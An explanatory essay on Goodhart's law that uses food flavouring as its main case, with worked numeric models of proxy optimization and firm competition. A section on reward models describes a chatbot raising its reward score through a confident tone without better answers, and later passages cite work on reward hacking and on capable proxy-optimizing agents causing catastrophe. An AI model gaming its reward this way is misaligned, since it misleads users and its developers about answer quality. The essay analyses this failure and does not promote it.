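# Why optimizers that compete for a cue both exaggerate it and strip out what it signals

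## Cues, proxies and the claim about optimizers

People and animals choose food by cues, such as smells, tastes and colours, that normally accompany something their bodies need. Ripe fruit smells sweet because it contains sugar, but a fruit-flavoured snack can smell stronger than any fruit without containing any. Froot Loops, an American breakfast cereal, consists largely of refined corn, wheat and oat flours and gets its fruit flavour from added sugars and compounds that imitate fruit, according to Think Global Health's *How Ultra Processed Foods Take Pointers From Big Tobacco*.

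One explanation for such products is that a firm searching for whatever makes customers respond will tend to exaggerate the cue and drop the costly ingredient that made it informative, both for the same reason. This explanation applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once somebody uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 when writing about monetary policy.

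The *goal* is what someone needs or wants, here nourishment. A *proxy* is anything they measure or sense in place of the goal, and a *cue* is a proxy that an organism senses, such as the smell of a fig. The *chooser* is whoever selects or rewards by the proxy, such as a lemur in a fig tree or a shopper in an aisle. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for options that score higher on the proxy. A product-development team is an optimizer, and so is natural selection, even though it has no intentions. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that even random mutation will eventually produce the options that raise a proxy most efficiently, whatever those options do to the goal.

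The smell of a fruit can indicate how much sugar it contains because the fruit makes some of its scent from sugar. According to *Fruit scent as an honest signal for fruit quality* (Nevo, Valenta and colleagues, 2022), some of the sugar in a ripening fruit ferments into ethanol. An enzyme then joins ethanol and other alcohols to acids, which yields esters, the compounds that people describe as fruity. The supply of alcohol often limits this reaction, so more sugar can mean more ester. But in marula, an African fruit, more of the main ester goes with less sugar, possibly because the sugar declines while the ester builds up as the fruit ages. A scent that tracks sugar also need not track other nutrients, and *Signal and reward in wild fleshy fruits* reports no link between scent and protein.

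In the fruit, sugar causes the smell. If someone makes the ester in a factory and sprays it on a cracker, the cracker smells stronger but contains no more sugar. A nose can detect the ester but not where it came from, so the smell no longer reliably indicates sugar, as it did when sugar was the usual cause. A *bypass route* is a way to raise a cue without supplying what it signals, and added flavouring is the clearest example.

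### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, introduced the usual classification of these failures in his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which is dated 30 December 2017 on the EA Forum. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then defined each type and gave a simple model of it. In the paper's basic set-up, a chooser who cannot observe the goal $G$ observes a proxy $M$ instead and accepts every option whose $M$ exceeds some threshold.

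Regressional failure comes from noise. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, the most fragrant figs include both sugary ones and ones that happen to smell strong for their sugar content. A lemur that takes the most fragrant fig still does better than one that picks at random, but it gets less sugar than the smell suggests. Any inexact measure has this problem, but its severity depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, a higher proxy goes with a *lower* goal among the top scorers.

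Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Sweetness may be a good guide to useful energy among wild fruits but a bad one among syrups far sweeter than any fruit. Either the rule linking proxy to goal was a simplification that happened to work over the old range, or the world behaves differently outside that range.

In causal failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. For example, strawberry flavouring makes a yoghurt smell of strawberries without adding any. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella.

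Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims. A snack maker, for example, earns money from a sale whether or not the snack nourishes anyone. If its staff know that customers choose by smell, they have a reason to spend money on the smell.

The four kinds of failure overlap a good deal. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that an agent with other aims does damage through the other three mechanisms, by pushing the proxy to an extreme, worsening the noise or intervening on a cause. John and colleagues go further and treat causal and adversarial failure as functionally equivalent, since the two differ only in how the proxy goes up. That seems right for food, because "adversarial" identifies who changed the snack, and we still need "extremal" or "causal" to describe what happened to it.

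The claim about firms describes a *compound failure*, in which extremal and causal failure occur in the same product. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that the types of failure often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant add that, as optimization gets stronger, the types appear in a rough order, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If this order is right, a modest search will turn up fakes (causal failure) first, and a harder search will add exaggeration (extremal failure).

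### The thesis and its conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made an early, informal version of the argument in a March 2007 essay, now hosted on Read the Sequences. He wrote that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. He described tastiness as something that people had reverse-engineered and matched with an artificial substance. He also mentioned the reply that consumers might rationally prefer such things, using a computer game as his example, but declined to discuss it.

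The candy bar is an awkward example because whether it counts as a proxy failure depends on the goal. Sugar is a cheap source of both sweetness and energy, so the bar supplies the energy that sweetness signals. If the goal is energy, the maker has exaggerated the cue but faked nothing. The maker has left something out only if the goal includes the fibre and vitamins that come with sugar in fruit. John and colleagues point out that calling a case a proxy failure requires first attributing a goal to somebody, and for food that goal needs to be chosen before the evidence is examined.

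The thesis is a conditional. An optimizer will tend to exaggerate a cue and strip out what it signals if:

1. Choice follows the cue. Where customers choose by price, by a label or by how they felt the day after, a stronger smell earns little.
2. A bypass route exists. Biologists use the term "index signal" for a signal so tightly tied to the underlying quality that no animal can fake it, and a cue of that kind would be safe.
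3. The bypass route costs less per unit of cue than the honest route.
4. The response keeps rising beyond the natural range. Biologists call a stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one a *supernormal stimulus*.
5. Correction is weak or slow. Customers might learn that the smell no longer means anything, a rival might win them with the real ingredient, or a regulator might step in.

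In a made-up example, a snack maker can add smell with fruit at 10 cents a unit or with flavouring at 1 cent a unit. The first unit of smell brings in 12 cents of extra revenue, the second 11, and so on down to 1 cent for the twelfth. With fruit alone, the maker stops at three units, because a fourth would cost 10 cents and bring in 9. With flavouring, the maker can profitably go on to twelve. The lower price of flavouring therefore leads the maker both to drop the fruit and to make the smell four times as strong.

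Changing one assumption can produce one failure without the other, or neither. If customers stopped responding to extra smell at three units, flavouring would still replace the fruit, but the snack would smell as it always had. If fruit cost one cent a unit and flavouring two, the snack would have twelve units of smell and plenty of fruit. If flavouring cost 11 cents, nothing would change. If buyers noticed within a week that the snack left them hungry and stopped buying it, the new recipe would not last. So a food with an exaggerated cue and its nutrients intact does not refute the thesis, provided the nutritious ingredient was the cheapest source of the cue. It would count against the thesis if a cheaper substitute had been available all along and customers had no good way to tell the difference.

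John and colleagues use two more general conditions. The chooser's feedback must have consequences for whoever produces the proxy, and there must be many causal paths to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. From these they derive a pressure that makes the proxy and the goal diverge. They do not derive the specific combination of exaggeration and loss, which depends on the relative resources each action takes and the shape of the response. They observe from past cases that actions affecting only the proxy often seem to take fewer resources, and they describe their link between complexity and failure as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. They also list factors that limit the pressure, including selection on the chooser, because a lemur that was regularly fooled by empty figs would leave fewer descendants. Mathematical models show a related result: under certain assumptions,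 an optimizer with limited resources reduces whatever its score omits.

### Three rival accounts

One explanation for misleading cues is chance mismatch, since human senses evolved among wild foods and now operate in supermarkets. John and colleagues expect even random change to weaken the link between cue and nutrient, because a cue can fit only the surroundings in which it evolved and could fail in countless others. They argue that search weakens the link further by steering towards the surroundings in which it fails. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, likewise combines an old reward system with products that firms engineer to exploit it. Mismatch is therefore part of the thesis, and probably explains why the response to a cue keeps rising beyond the natural range. The disagreement is over whether chance would be enough without search.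 If it were, errors should run in both directions, with some modern foods too bland for the nourishment they contain, and the strength of a cue should be a poor guide to what is missing.

Ordinary cost-cutting explains the missing fruit very well. Fruit is expensive, it spoils, and its quality varies between harvests. A manufacturer with no interest in anyone's senses would still want to use less of it and add just enough flavouring to keep customers from complaining. But cost-cutting gives no reason to pay for a smell stronger than the old recipe had. To tell whether it is the whole explanation, we can check whether the smell is about as strong as before or much stronger.

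**Customers get what they want.** People eat for pleasure, convenience and company as well as nourishment, and they may know what is in the packet. John and colleagues give an example that counts against their own general argument. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, separates sweetness from energy, and people buy it for that reason. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even an addict's consumption reflects the addict's preferences. If that is true by definition, no evidence about food could count against it. A testable version would be that people keep choosing these foods, without regret, once they know the contents and have lived with the results.

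| Account | Strength of the cue | The costly ingredient | How firms develop products | Customers who know the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thesis | Beyond the natural range, and rising as the search goes on | Falls in the same products, where a cheaper bypass exists | They test versions and keep those that raise the response | Often eat more than they mean to |
| Chance mismatch | Too strong in some foods, too weak in others | Varies independently of the cue | They do not search for a stronger response | Often eat more than they mean to |
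| Cost-cutting | Close to the familiar level | Falls most where it costs most | They look for cheaper recipes that taste the same | Would take the old recipe at the same price |
| Customers' wants | Wherever customers like it best | Stays where customers value it | They find out what customers want and supply it | Keep buying, without regret |

A correlation across foods between strong cues and missing nutrients would fit the thesis but would be weak evidence for it, because refining concentrates sugar and removes fibre in a single step, even when no one is trying to make the food sweeter. Evidence about how firms search, and what they keep and discard, better distinguishes the possible explanations. More than one explanation can also be true of the same product. For example, a firm might remove fruit to save money and only later discover that extra flavouring increases sales.

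### Reward models as choosers

Developers of AI systems have built a second kind of chooser. They want a chatbot to give correct and helpful answers, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that developers rely on proxies because nobody knows how to write aims such as wellbeing or fairness as mathematics. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot, called the *policy*, towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The goal is a good answer, the proxy is the score, and the optimizer is the training process. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the broader case of agents that learn from a proxy reward. If the people who compared answers tended to favour a confident tone, that tone could be a bypass route, raising the score without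 improving the answer. It doesn't save money, as leaving out fruit does, but training may find it much sooner than a correct derivation. A reward model also has no appetite, so nobody can reply that the chooser simply wanted the product, and for questions with known answers, researchers can check directly whether the answers improved along with the score.

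## Mathematical models of searching for the highest proxy score

Whether a search for stronger cues also removes nutrients depends on what produces the cue, what produces the nourishment, and the resources each requires. John and colleagues diagram three kinds of cause. Some raise only the goal (nourishment), such as a protein nobody can smell or taste. Others, such as ripe fruit, raise both the goal and the proxy (the cue), and others, such as flavouring, raise only the proxy. A chooser who rewards the proxy hopes to get more fruit, but flavouring earns the same reward and the tasteless protein earns none.

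The dead rats in the title of their paper come from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later paid 1 cent for each rat's tail. People could then cut off a rat's tail and release the rat, which could still breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails, which raised the proxy and directly harmed the goal. John and colleagues note that the diagram for Hanoi would therefore need an extra arrow.

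Search is expected to drift towards causes that raise only the proxy, because these often seem to take fewer resources. For example, a snack maker who wants the cheapest strawberry smell can consider every way of producing it, including strawberries. A snack maker who also wants the snack to be nourishing can consider only some of those ways. The cheapest way to produce the smell therefore never costs more than the cheapest way that also makes the snack nourishing, and it will probably cost less when there are many ways to choose from. The costs can be equal, though, as with the sugar in a candy bar, which supplies both sweetness and energy.

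### Features that the proxy leaves out

The diagram has no quantities, so we can't use it to predict how far the drift will go. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a model that we can use for this. In the model, a person wants a robot to improve the world, which is described as a list of features. True value rises with every feature, but the score the person writes down can cover only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible value. All the features draw on a fixed budget, so at some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

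Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the search settles on a state, every feature that the score leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the score, which would free some of the budget. Spending that budget on a feature that the score includes would raise the score, so the search would not have settled yet.

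*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces a similar result in economics to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards the tasks an employer can measure.

The theorem doesn't show that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal", since a feature may not be worth the resources it uses. They therefore add a condition called Compactness, which roughly requires that changing the world far enough in any direction will either exceed the budget or bring true value below any given level. They prove that if Compactness holds, and if some feature left out of the proxy can fall low enough, the search will eventually push true value below any given level.

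One example is a website that ranks content. Its true value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these features can add up to at most 100. When the score covers only revenue and engagement, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens when the score covers any other pair of features.

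### When a missing feature makes things worse

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that Compactness is the wrong condition. In one of his examples there are two features, $x$ and $y$, and neither can fall below zero. The budget is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20,$$

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. True value is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$ alone. The best possible state has $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A search for the highest $x$ ends with $y$ at zero and $x$ at about 4.25, so true value is also 4.25.

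The search can lower or raise true value, depending on the starting point. If the world starts at (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), true value rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the search removes all of $y$, because the search also uses the 12 of 20 budget units that were unused at (2, 2).

Neth calls Compactness too weak because it holds from both starting points, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful search from the mildly helpful one. He also calls it too strong because it rules out any measure of value that has a floor. If we map $x + y$ onto a scale from 0 to 1 without reordering the states, Compactness fails, but the search for the highest $x$ still ends in the same corner, well short of the best state.

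Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one left-out feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some left-out feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today.

Under Minimal Balance, the search misses the best state, and under Actual Balance, it ends in a worse state than it started in. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Neth measures a loss corresponding to each condition. The loss relative to the best possible state is about 2.4 from both starting points. The loss relative to the starting state is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

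Actual Balance seems to deserve the most attention for food, because it makes the comparison depend on what people ate before. Cheap energy with little fibre could improve the diet of someone who was short of food but worsen the diet of someone who already ate well. Neth's results cover only where a search ends, not how long it takes or whether true value rises for a while on the way.

### A worked example with nutrient and flavouring

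In Neth's example, the proxy is one of the things we value. A food cue is different because a food maker can produce it with the nutrient it signals or with something else. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

A food contains $n$ units of nutrient and $f$ units of flavouring. Each unit of either adds one unit of cue, so the strength of the cue is $s = n + f$. Nutrient costs 4 a unit, flavouring costs 1, and the maker can spend at most 12:

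$$4n + f \le 12.$$

In natural foods $s$ runs from 0 to 3. The customer's welfare is the amount of nutrient minus a penalty for any cue beyond that range:

$$W = n - 0.1 \cdot \max(0,\, s - 3)^2.$$

An honest maker spends the whole budget on nutrient, which gives $n = 3$, $s = 3$ and a welfare of 3. Suppose instead that customers buy whatever has the strongest cue. Removing one unit of nutrient weakens the cue by 1 but frees 4 units of money, which buy enough flavouring to strengthen it by 4. Each swap therefore strengthens the cue by 3. Welfare falls to 1.1 after one swap and −2.6 after two. After three, no nutrient is left, the cue is 12 and welfare is −8.1.

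A maker who only wanted to cut costs would instead replace three units of nutrient with three of flavouring, keep the cue at its old strength and save the remaining 9. The nutrient would be gone and welfare would be zero, but the cue would not be exaggerated.

Welfare falls by 11.1 in total, with 3 due to the lost nutrient and 8.1 to the penalty. The example assumes the penalty, so it isn't evidence that a strong cue is harmful in itself. It does show that the strong cue and the missing nutrient occur together.

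We can connect this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem by describing the food in terms of $s$ and $n$ instead of $n$ and $f$. Since $f = s - n$, the budget becomes $s + 3n \le 12$. For a given cue strength, each unit of nutrient uses 3 more units of the budget and does nothing for the maker's score, so the search drives it to zero. The theorem applies even though too much cue lowers welfare because, as Neth points out, it requires only that the *proxy* rises with the features it covers.

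**If flavouring costs more.** At a price of 5 a unit, flavouring is a more expensive source of cue than nutrient, so the maker uses only nutrient and welfare is 3. In terms of $s$ and $n$, the budget is now $5s - n \le 12$. Adding nutrient therefore lowers the cost of a given cue, and the theorem no longer applies. The nutrient disappears completely as soon as flavouring costs less than 4, but the exaggeration grows gradually as the price falls. Flavouring at 3 a unit gives a cue of 4 and a welfare of −0.1, while flavouring at 2 gives a cue of 6 and a welfare of −0.9.

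Suppose that flavouring costs 1 again but appeal peaks at a cue of 6. The maker can reach 6 with flavouring alone, at a cost of 6, and welfare is −0.9. The maker still removes the nutrient but has no reason to raise the cue above 6. This result needs the extra assumption that the maker wants to keep unspent money. A recipe with 2 units of nutrient and 4 of flavouring has the same appeal, costs exactly 12 and gives a welfare of 1.1. A maker who only wanted appeal would have no reason to prefer either recipe, so in this case the maker removes the nutrient to cut costs.

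Suppose customers can tell how much nutrient a food contains, perhaps by how full they feel afterwards, and their response is $s + wn$. Each unit of nutrient then adds $1 + w$ to the response at a cost of 4, while each unit of flavouring adds 1 at a cost of 1. The food keeps its nutrient only if $1 + w > 4$, which means $w > 3$. Customers who give detected nutrient twice as much weight as the cue ($w = 2$) therefore still get none.

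| Case | Nutrient | Flavouring | Cue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest food | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Maker keeps the old cue and saves money | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Maker seeks the strongest cue | 0 | 12 | 12 | −8.1 |
| Same, but flavouring costs 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Appeal peaks at 6, and maker keeps unspent money | 0 | 6 | 6 | −0.9 |
| Customers detect nutrient, with $w$ above 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

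These all-or-nothing results depend on the linear relationships in the example. If flavouring tasted worse in larger amounts, or if the first bit of fruit improved the smell more than the last, many makers would use a mixture.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the related example of a restaurant run by an agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and measures both accurately. If the agent has learned the wrong trade-off between them, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Including a feature in the score therefore doesn't protect that feature, just as a $w$ of 2 doesn't protect the nutrient.

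### Several cues at once

Real foods have a smell, a colour, a texture and an aftertaste, and a maker may have to fake each one separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when having to fake features separately is enough to keep honest effort worthwhile. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several actions. An evaluator sees only the features these actions produce and announces a rule for turning them into a score.

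Whether an evaluator can induce honest effort depends on substitutability, the smallest amount of effort that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of honest effort does. If that amount is less than one unit, the person will put no effort into the honest action under any rule where better features never lower the score and there is always some feature worth raising. Otherwise, the evaluator can choose feature weights that make the honest action the best choice.

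Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a student who has a test and some homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone. Cheating and copying each raise one score faster than studying does. But matching an hour of studying on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 80 minutes in all, so a teacher who weights the two scores suitably can get the student to do nothing but study. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes would replace the hour of studying, and no weights would get the student to do nothing but study.

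The nutrient example has only one cue, and flavouring costing 1 can replace nutrient costing 4. If each unit of fruit also added a unit of colour, the maker would need both flavouring and colouring, at a total cost of perhaps 2, and would still drop the fruit. With five such cues, each needing its own fake at a cost of 1, fruit would be cheaper than the fakes, but customers would have to care about all five. If most people choose by smell and colour, the maker needs to fake only those.

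This also limits how customers can protect themselves. If there is a cheap fake for every cue they use, giving more weight to one cue and less to another won't bring the nutrient back. They need a new source of information that the fakes don't affect.

### Changing the proxy or stopping early

The theorems so far assume that the proxy stays fixed during the search. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a person who can revise it at regular intervals. They define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in true value from raising it slightly, divided by the cost of doing so. At each step, the person gives the robot a score that covers only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot must hold all others constant. The robot then moves resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive one, and under some further assumptions the process converges on the best possible state.

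Neth objects that this requires the person to know the sensitivity of every feature, and someone who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better proxy, which requires knowing only whether true value is going up or down. He acknowledges that even this can be hard to know, because the effects may take time to appear and may have other causes. For example, a shopper may feel unwell a month after changing breakfast cereals, and the cereal may not be the cause.

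Another approach is to limit the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent with sufficiently limited abilities can improve on today's results even if its proxy contains little information about the true goal. A sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same proxy would cause a catastrophe. But limiting the search doesn't always make improvement possible. In the nutrient example, someone who starts with honest food is worse off after the first swap.

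### When the proxy is the goal plus an error

Other models start from the equation for regressional failure, $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the error, and include no budget or maker. They describe how the goal $G$ changes as a chooser accepts only higher and higher values of the proxy $M$. The result depends largely on the *tails* of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal distributions have light tails, while a power law has a heavy tail, so enormous values are uncommon but not extremely rare.

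The tails of the goal and error distributions affect the most likely explanation for a very high score. If both tails are light, a fruit with an extraordinary smell probably has both a lot of sugar and a lucky error, since an extreme value of either alone would be very unlikely. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the most likely explanation is one huge error, and the fruit's sugar content is probably ordinary.

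Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four possible outcomes as the threshold for $M$ rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of goal and proxy above the threshold | Average goal above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
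| Strong | Not part of the definition | Goes to its minimum |

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* defines the terms differently, using "weak" to mean that further selection is useless and "strong" to mean that it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) follows that older usage.

**Normal errors.** If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign form. For a high threshold $m$, the average goal among the options that pass is about

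$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G, \xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} \cdot m.$$

If the goal has a variance of 1 and an independent error has a variance of 0.25, the options that pass the threshold have an average goal value of about 80% of the threshold. As the threshold rises, the proxy becomes worse at ranking the options that pass, but their average goal value still increases.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value among options above the proxy threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a very light tail and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without bound. The paper also proves that the result depends on the error's tail in a similar way for AI policies trained with a penalty on KL divergence,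 a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting model.

In intermediate cases, a heavy-tailed error makes the average goal rise and then fall as selection gets stricter. *On Goodhart's law* estimates when the fall may begin. If the goal and the proxy have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, selecting less than roughly the top half may already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is around the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are rough guides, since the turning point depends on the distributions. In one of the paper's examples, where the goal also had a heavy tail, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

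*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations of a chooser that draws candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. With normally distributed errors, drawing more candidates kept improving the winner's true quality, up to the limit of 512. With the heaviest-tailed errors, quality eventually declined at all six levels of correlation between score and quality, though the decline came later and was smaller when the correlation was higher.

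**Errors that depend on the goal.** If the error is independent of the goal, extreme selection can at worst bring the chooser back to the average option. The result can be worse than average only if the error is related to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with small values of the goal, and extreme selection drives the average value of the goal towards its minimum. *On Goodhart's law* gives a case in which the error's tail is heaviest for the worst options, and the average value of the goal falls without limit.

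Light tails do not guarantee that a higher proxy threshold selects better options. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Options within 1 of the average have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of the goal, but at very high thresholds nearly every option that passes is mediocre with a large error, and the average goal value of those that pass returns to zero.

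A maker's budget creates this sort of relationship. In the nutrient example, the flavouring can be treated as the error in the cue. Among recipes that spend the whole budget of 12, $f = 12 - 4n$, so less nutrient always means more flavouring, and the flavouring varies four times as widely as the nutrient. Adding the two gives $s = 12 - 3n$. A stronger cue therefore always means *less* nutrient among these recipes, even though the budget limits both amounts and so neither can have a heavy tail.

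This lets us distinguish the thesis from chance mismatch. If cues mislead people only because of accidental errors unrelated to nutrients, the foods with the strongest cues should contain at least about the average amount of nutrients. If makers fund cues with money they would otherwise spend on nutrients, those foods should contain less than the average. A low amount would not confirm the thesis, since refining could also explain it, but an amount near the average would count against the thesis.

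### Which of the five conditions each model needs

The models share the condition that choice follows the cue, but they differ on the other four.

| Model | Bypass route exists | Bypass is cheaper | Response keeps rising | Correction is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram (John and colleagues) | Needed | Often true in past cases, but not derived | Not needed for the pressure to begin | Decides whether the pressure leads to failure |
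| Budget theorem (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Built in, since the score can rise without the missing feature | Built in, since the missing feature uses up budget | Needed | Needed, since the proxy never changes |
| Substitution (Kleinberg and Raghavan) | Needed | Needed | Needed, though it may rise more and more slowly | Changing the weights doesn't help, but a new feature can |
| Nutrient and flavouring | Needed | Needed | Needed for unlimited exaggeration, but not for the loss of nutrient if the maker keeps unspent money | Needed, since $w$ must stay below 3 |
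| Goal plus error | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, since the chooser goes on preferring higher scores | Needed, since the chooser never learns about the error |

As in the earlier snack example, the price of producing the cue without what it signals affects both failures, while the response to cues beyond the natural range mainly affects the exaggeration. All five models take that response as given, and none includes rival sellers, who could either win customers back with food that has what the cue signals or exaggerate the cue further.

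## Economic models of firms competing for customers' responses

Rival sellers can make a market act as an optimizer even if none of them means to mislead anyone or knows why a product sells or what it lacks. For this to happen, products must differ, sales must depend on the differences, and firms must copy what sells. Suppose one bakery in a hundred happens to use more vanilla than the others and sells 10% more. If bakeries copy recipes in proportion to their sales, more than half will use the vanilla recipe after 49 rounds, and 99% after 97 rounds.

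*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) treats this kind of copying as cultural evolution, with business practices in place of genes and the proxy in place of fitness. A successful company's methods spread when it grows, founds spin-offs or attracts imitators. A more nourishing recipe would spread the same way if it sold better.

### The phishing equilibrium

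In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that if a human weakness offers unusual profits, some firm will exploit it. A Cato Institute review quotes their definition of phishing as getting people to do things that are in the phisherman's interest but not in the target's. According to an Independent Institute review, some targets, or "phools", misread reality, while others lack relevant knowledge. A shopper who thinks that strawberry yoghurt must contain strawberries would lack knowledge.

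Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that the book grew out of conversations with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about 25 years earlier. Kahneman had said that psychology regards people as machines prone to error, whereas the basic idea of economics is equilibrium, in which someone takes every opportunity for profit. Together, these ideas imply that someone will also profit from people's errors.

Akerlof and Shiller compare competition among businesses to a supermarket checkout, in a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Angling for Dollars* (2015). Arriving shoppers each choose the shortest queue, so no queue stays much shorter than the others. Businesspeople likewise look for unusual profits when they choose what to sell, so those profits soon disappear. One of Akerlof and Shiller's examples is Cinnabon, a chain that attracts customers with the smell of hot cinnamon rolls. They write that if its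 founders hadn't done this, someone else would sooner or later have had a similar idea.

Competition can also make a proxy less accurate. Akerlof describes how credit-rating agencies built their reputations over almost a century, during which the firms that sought ratings wanted them to be accurate. When finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business. Investors still relied on the ratings, and the agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities until the crash of 2008.

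Econlib's *Phools and Their Money* restates the argument as a case of perfectly inelastic demand, where customers buy the same amount at any price, and perfectly elastic supply, where new sellers enter whenever they can make a profit. But many real customers cut back when prices rise, and some learn from experience. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect firms to try to exploit every profitable weakness in customers, though these weaknesses may not all stay profitable.

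### Braganza's model of competition by proxy

Braganza, a neuroscientist and one of John's co-authors, models a group of typically 100 competitors, who could be scientists, hospitals or companies. Each has a practice, which the model represents as a direction, and puts an amount of effort $e$ into it. The angle $\gamma$ between the proxy and the goal shows how well the proxy captures the goal, and $\theta$ is the angle between a competitor's practice and the proxy. The competitor's proxy value and goal value are

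$$V^p = e\cos\theta, \qquad V^g = e\cos(\gamma - \theta).$$

For example, suppose $e$ is 10. If $\gamma$ is 45°, a practice aimed entirely at the proxy scores 10 on the proxy and produces 7.1 units of the goal. If $\gamma$ is 90°, it produces none of the goal, and if $\gamma$ is 135°, it does 7.1 units of harm. Sweetening food with sugar might resemble the 45° case if the goal is energy, while adding flavouring resembles the 90° case.

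Competitors choose their effort by weighing its burden against the benefits of ranking highly on the proxy and, in some versions, of serving the goal for its own sake. Those that rank too low risk elimination. A newcomer replaces each eliminated competitor and copies a randomly chosen winner's practice, with a small random change.

When $\gamma$ is 45°, the average practice starts halfway between goal and proxy and drifts towards the proxy, faster under stronger competition. In the main version, no competitor changes its own practice, so the drift comes entirely from elimination and copying. The drift continues until practices aim only at the proxy, unless competitors care about the goal, in which case it stops earlier. Braganza calls the result "lock-in", because competition can keep practices close to the proxy even when everyone values the goal.

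In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2018) ran an earlier version for 10,000 steps. The stopping point depended mainly on $\gamma$ and on how much competitors cared about the goal. Stronger competition mostly made them reach that point sooner. When competitors could also choose their own practices, the average practice settled about twice as far from the proxy.

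In the model, exaggeration can arise without cheap ingredients because competitors need to outrank one another, and each one's extra effort raises the score the others must beat. But very strong competition discourages many of them, and in runs of 100 steps both proxy and goal values were highest when competition was moderate. The model leaves out customers who learn to judge by something else, which is the main way a market might correct itself.

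### The case for trusting customers' choices

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, define rationality as a consistent plan to maximize utility over time. As Gruber and Köszegi (2001) summarize the theory, people recognize that a good is addictive and may still choose it because the gains exceed all the costs, including those of future addiction. Past consumption strongly affects present consumption, so a small change can grow into heavy use or lead to complete abstinence. Someone who eats a packet of biscuits every day for years and then gives them up overnight could therefore be following one consistent plan. On this view, a firm that makes its biscuits more appealing benefits its customers.

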